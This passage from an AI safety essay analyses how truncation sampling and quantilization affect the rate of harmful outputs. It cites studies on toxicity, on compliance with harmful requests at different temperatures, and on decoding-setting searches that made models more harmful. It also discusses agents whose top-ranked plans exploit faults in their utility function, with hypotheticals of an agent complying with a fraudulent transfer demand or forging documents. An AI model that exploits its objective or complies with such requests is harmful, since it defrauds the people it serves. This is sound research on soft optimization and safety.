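The usual step-by-step rescaling makes "Move everything" the more likely of the two. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) also criticizes this rescaling because it can make less desirable texts more frequent.

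The last column shows the remedy that both papers propose. This remedy cuts the same tokens but divides the probability of every surviving text by the same number, so the texts keep their relative probabilities. Gareev and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two versions is at most T × ln(1/p), or 5.1 nats for 100 tokens at p = 0.95. For some models, the divergence itself grows in proportion to length.

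Rescaling over whole texts removes this distortion, but it doesn't make disasters rarer in general. The common factor can still be as high as p⁻ᵀ, and in the 20-token example it is the same 8.2. Rescaling also gives worse text. Gareev and colleagues approximated it by drawing 500 candidate texts for each output and accepting or rejecting them in turn. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, the MAUVE score fell from 0.575 to 0.124. The texts were shorter and more repetitive, because each added token lowers a text's probability, but only slightly if the text is repeating itself. Their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and they think that better-calibrated models might do better.

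Another option is to cut whole texts whose total probability is too low. This would remove the 20-token disaster, which is about 10,000 times less likely than a typical ungarbled plan of the same length. But it fails when there are many ways to word the right action and few ways to word the wrong one. Suppose ten billion equally likely polite emails would pay the invoice correctly. Each has a probability of at most one in ten billion, while a blunt order to transfer everything might have a single wording with a probability of one in a million. Any cutoff high enough to remove the blunt order would also remove every polite email.

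### An unusual prompt can leave nothing to cut

Truncation removes tokens based only on how likely they are after the current prefix, so it can remove a safe response because it is rare. Suppose the bookkeeper receives a message, apparently from the firm's director, that demands an urgent transfer of the whole balance to a new account. An order to empty the account is then a natural reply. If the imitator assigns a probability of 92% to a word that starts to comply and 6% to a word that starts to question the message, min-p with b = 0.1 cuts the second word and makes compliance certain.

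The prediction may be accurate, since this kind of fraud works on real people. In that case the quantilizer's guarantee relative to people in the same situation still holds, but their behavior is no longer a safe base distribution.

Carey's comparison of a prompted text model to a quantilizer with a very low q suggests that the effect can be enormous. Suppose one human text in a billion contains a certain prompt, and one in ten billion contains the prompt followed by a harmful reply. The reply then has a probability of 10% given the prompt. If a single token determines whether the reply is harmful, min-p with b = 0.1 always keeps that token, because the most likely token has a probability of at most 90% and the cutoff is therefore at most 9%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then choose the harmful reply every time.

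Toxic language provides some evidence for this. In *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022), the language models GPT-2 Large and CTRL each continued 5,000 ordinary story prompts and 5,000 toxic ones, and an automatic detector scored the results from 0 to 1. On the story prompts, toxicity rose with larger values of k. With nucleus sampling, it rose only once p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that the toxic tokens were in the last 10% or 20% of the distribution. On the toxic prompts, the trend reversed because toxic tokens were among the most likely ones. Tighter truncation made GPT-2's output slightly more toxic (0.49 at k = 10, 0.47 at k = 40).

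Even on story prompts, GPT-2 with k = 10 scored 0.22, while a sample of its training data scored 0.13. Xu and colleagues attribute this kind of excess to a learned distribution that is flatter than the data. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because k = 10 removes nearly all of the tail. Part of the gap may come from the difference between stories and web pages.

### Truncation settings and harmful output

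When individual words cause the harm, looser truncation generally allows more of it. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo continue prompts about people of different sexes, races, religions and sexual orientations. As k in top-k sampling varied from 10 to 2,000, the share of GPT-2's texts that showed low regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text, and both models used more negative words as p in nucleus sampling rose. With enough tuning, top-k, nucleus sampling and temperature could all reach about the same balance of quality, variety and negativity.

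Truncation matters less when the harm is a whole answer, such as a chatbot's compliance with a dangerous request. *SafeChain* (2025) found that top-p and top-k did not significantly affect the safety of reasoning models, but temperature did. The safety score of one small DeepSeek model fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with extra safety training. Harmful answers became somewhat more common with looser truncation and much more common at temperatures above 0.8 on the harder of two tests. In *Code Red!* (2025), an automatic search varied temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty to make ten models as harmful as possible on programming requests, but it had made little difference after ten rounds per model.

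These results fit the two imaginary disasters. An insult can depend on one unlikely word, but a harmful answer consists mostly of words that also appear in harmless answers. Once a model has started to comply with a harmful request, truncation may have no unlikely words left to remove.

But higher temperature doesn't always mean more harm. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four chat models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) in different runs. Full compliance was least common (3.0%) at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests that some of those responses may have been too incoherent to help anyone. Some verdicts also changed between runs with greedy decoding, because of hardware rounding differences and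 inconsistent judging, so small differences between settings mean little.

Truncation can remove this accidental protection by keeping text coherent at high temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models at temperature 2, each with a truncation rule. When a model's greedy response to a prompt was a refusal, 91.9% of its sampled responses were also refusals on average. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. When the greedy response was a harmless answer, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples were harmful.

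Howard and colleagues consider this last risk low. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a 1% harm rate in the base would make the bound useless for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The figures come from an extreme temperature and prompts often designed to cause trouble, so an imitator of careful people should do much better. But no experiment has measured how truncation changes harm rates near one in a million, and most experiments on whole answers used tuned chatbots instead of pure imitators.

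In Howard and colleagues' remedy, the program first generates the start of the greedy response. If that start resembles a refusal, the program finishes the response and returns it. Otherwise, it starts again and samples at high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method works because refusals are so uniform. On one test, 87 of one model's 91 refusals began with the same four words. An agent's catastrophic plans have no standard opening, so a program couldn't detect them this way.

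### Cutting off the top of the ranking

A different proposal is to trim the top of the quantilizer's utility ranking. The highest-scoring plans often exploit a fault in the utility function, so an agent might skip them and choose, for example, from plans between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth.

A standard quantilizer doesn't do this because its designers assume nothing about where the harmful plans rank. An agent that picks from the 85th to the 95th percentile has the same worst-case bound as one that picks from the top tenth, because both multiply the probability of each plan in their range by ten. The first agent gets less utility, and the harmful plans could just as well be in its range.

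Skipping the top-ranked actions helps if the harm is concentrated there. In the earlier invoice example, the one-in-a-million forgery ranks first. An agent that skips the best 0.01% and chooses from the next 1% never forges anything and always asks for a discount. It could still cause harms that don't raise the score, such as leaking the client's bank details in the email that asks for the discount.

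Gillen, in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, works out when skipping the top is the best policy. For each plan, the agent has a probability distribution over its true utility rather than a single estimate. The designers know that these distributions are fairly good on average for plans from the base distribution. Selecting more strongly can weaken that assurance by a factor of up to 1/q, as with any other cost. The agent then chooses the mix of plans with the highest true utility in the worst case that the assurance still allows.

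The answer depends on what "fairly good" means. If the designers have a limit on the average distance between estimated and true utility, the best policy is always an ordinary quantilizer. If they have a limit on the average log-loss of the agent's distributions at the true utility, the best policy sometimes leaves out the top of the ranking because the estimates there are too uncertain. Roughly, a plan with an estimated utility of 0.9 that might be worth only 0.2 is a worse choice than one that is almost certainly worth about 0.8.

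Gillen found this in small artificial examples, where the invented limit was more than ten times the actual average loss. The method also relies on the agent being uncertain about the plans whose utility it overestimates. If the agent is confident in such a plan, it has no reason to leave it out.

Designers who know exactly how the errors are distributed can do better still. They can calculate which score is best and choose a plan with that score, without randomizing. Suppose true utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one plan in 10,000 is a disaster whose score is 10 points too high. Only about one sound plan in a billion scores above 6, so nearly every plan above 6 is a disaster, and discarding those plans removes almost all the disasters. But if the error is 3 points instead of 10, disasters make up about 4.5% of the plans that score above 3.1, and discarding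 plans above 6 removes almost none of them.
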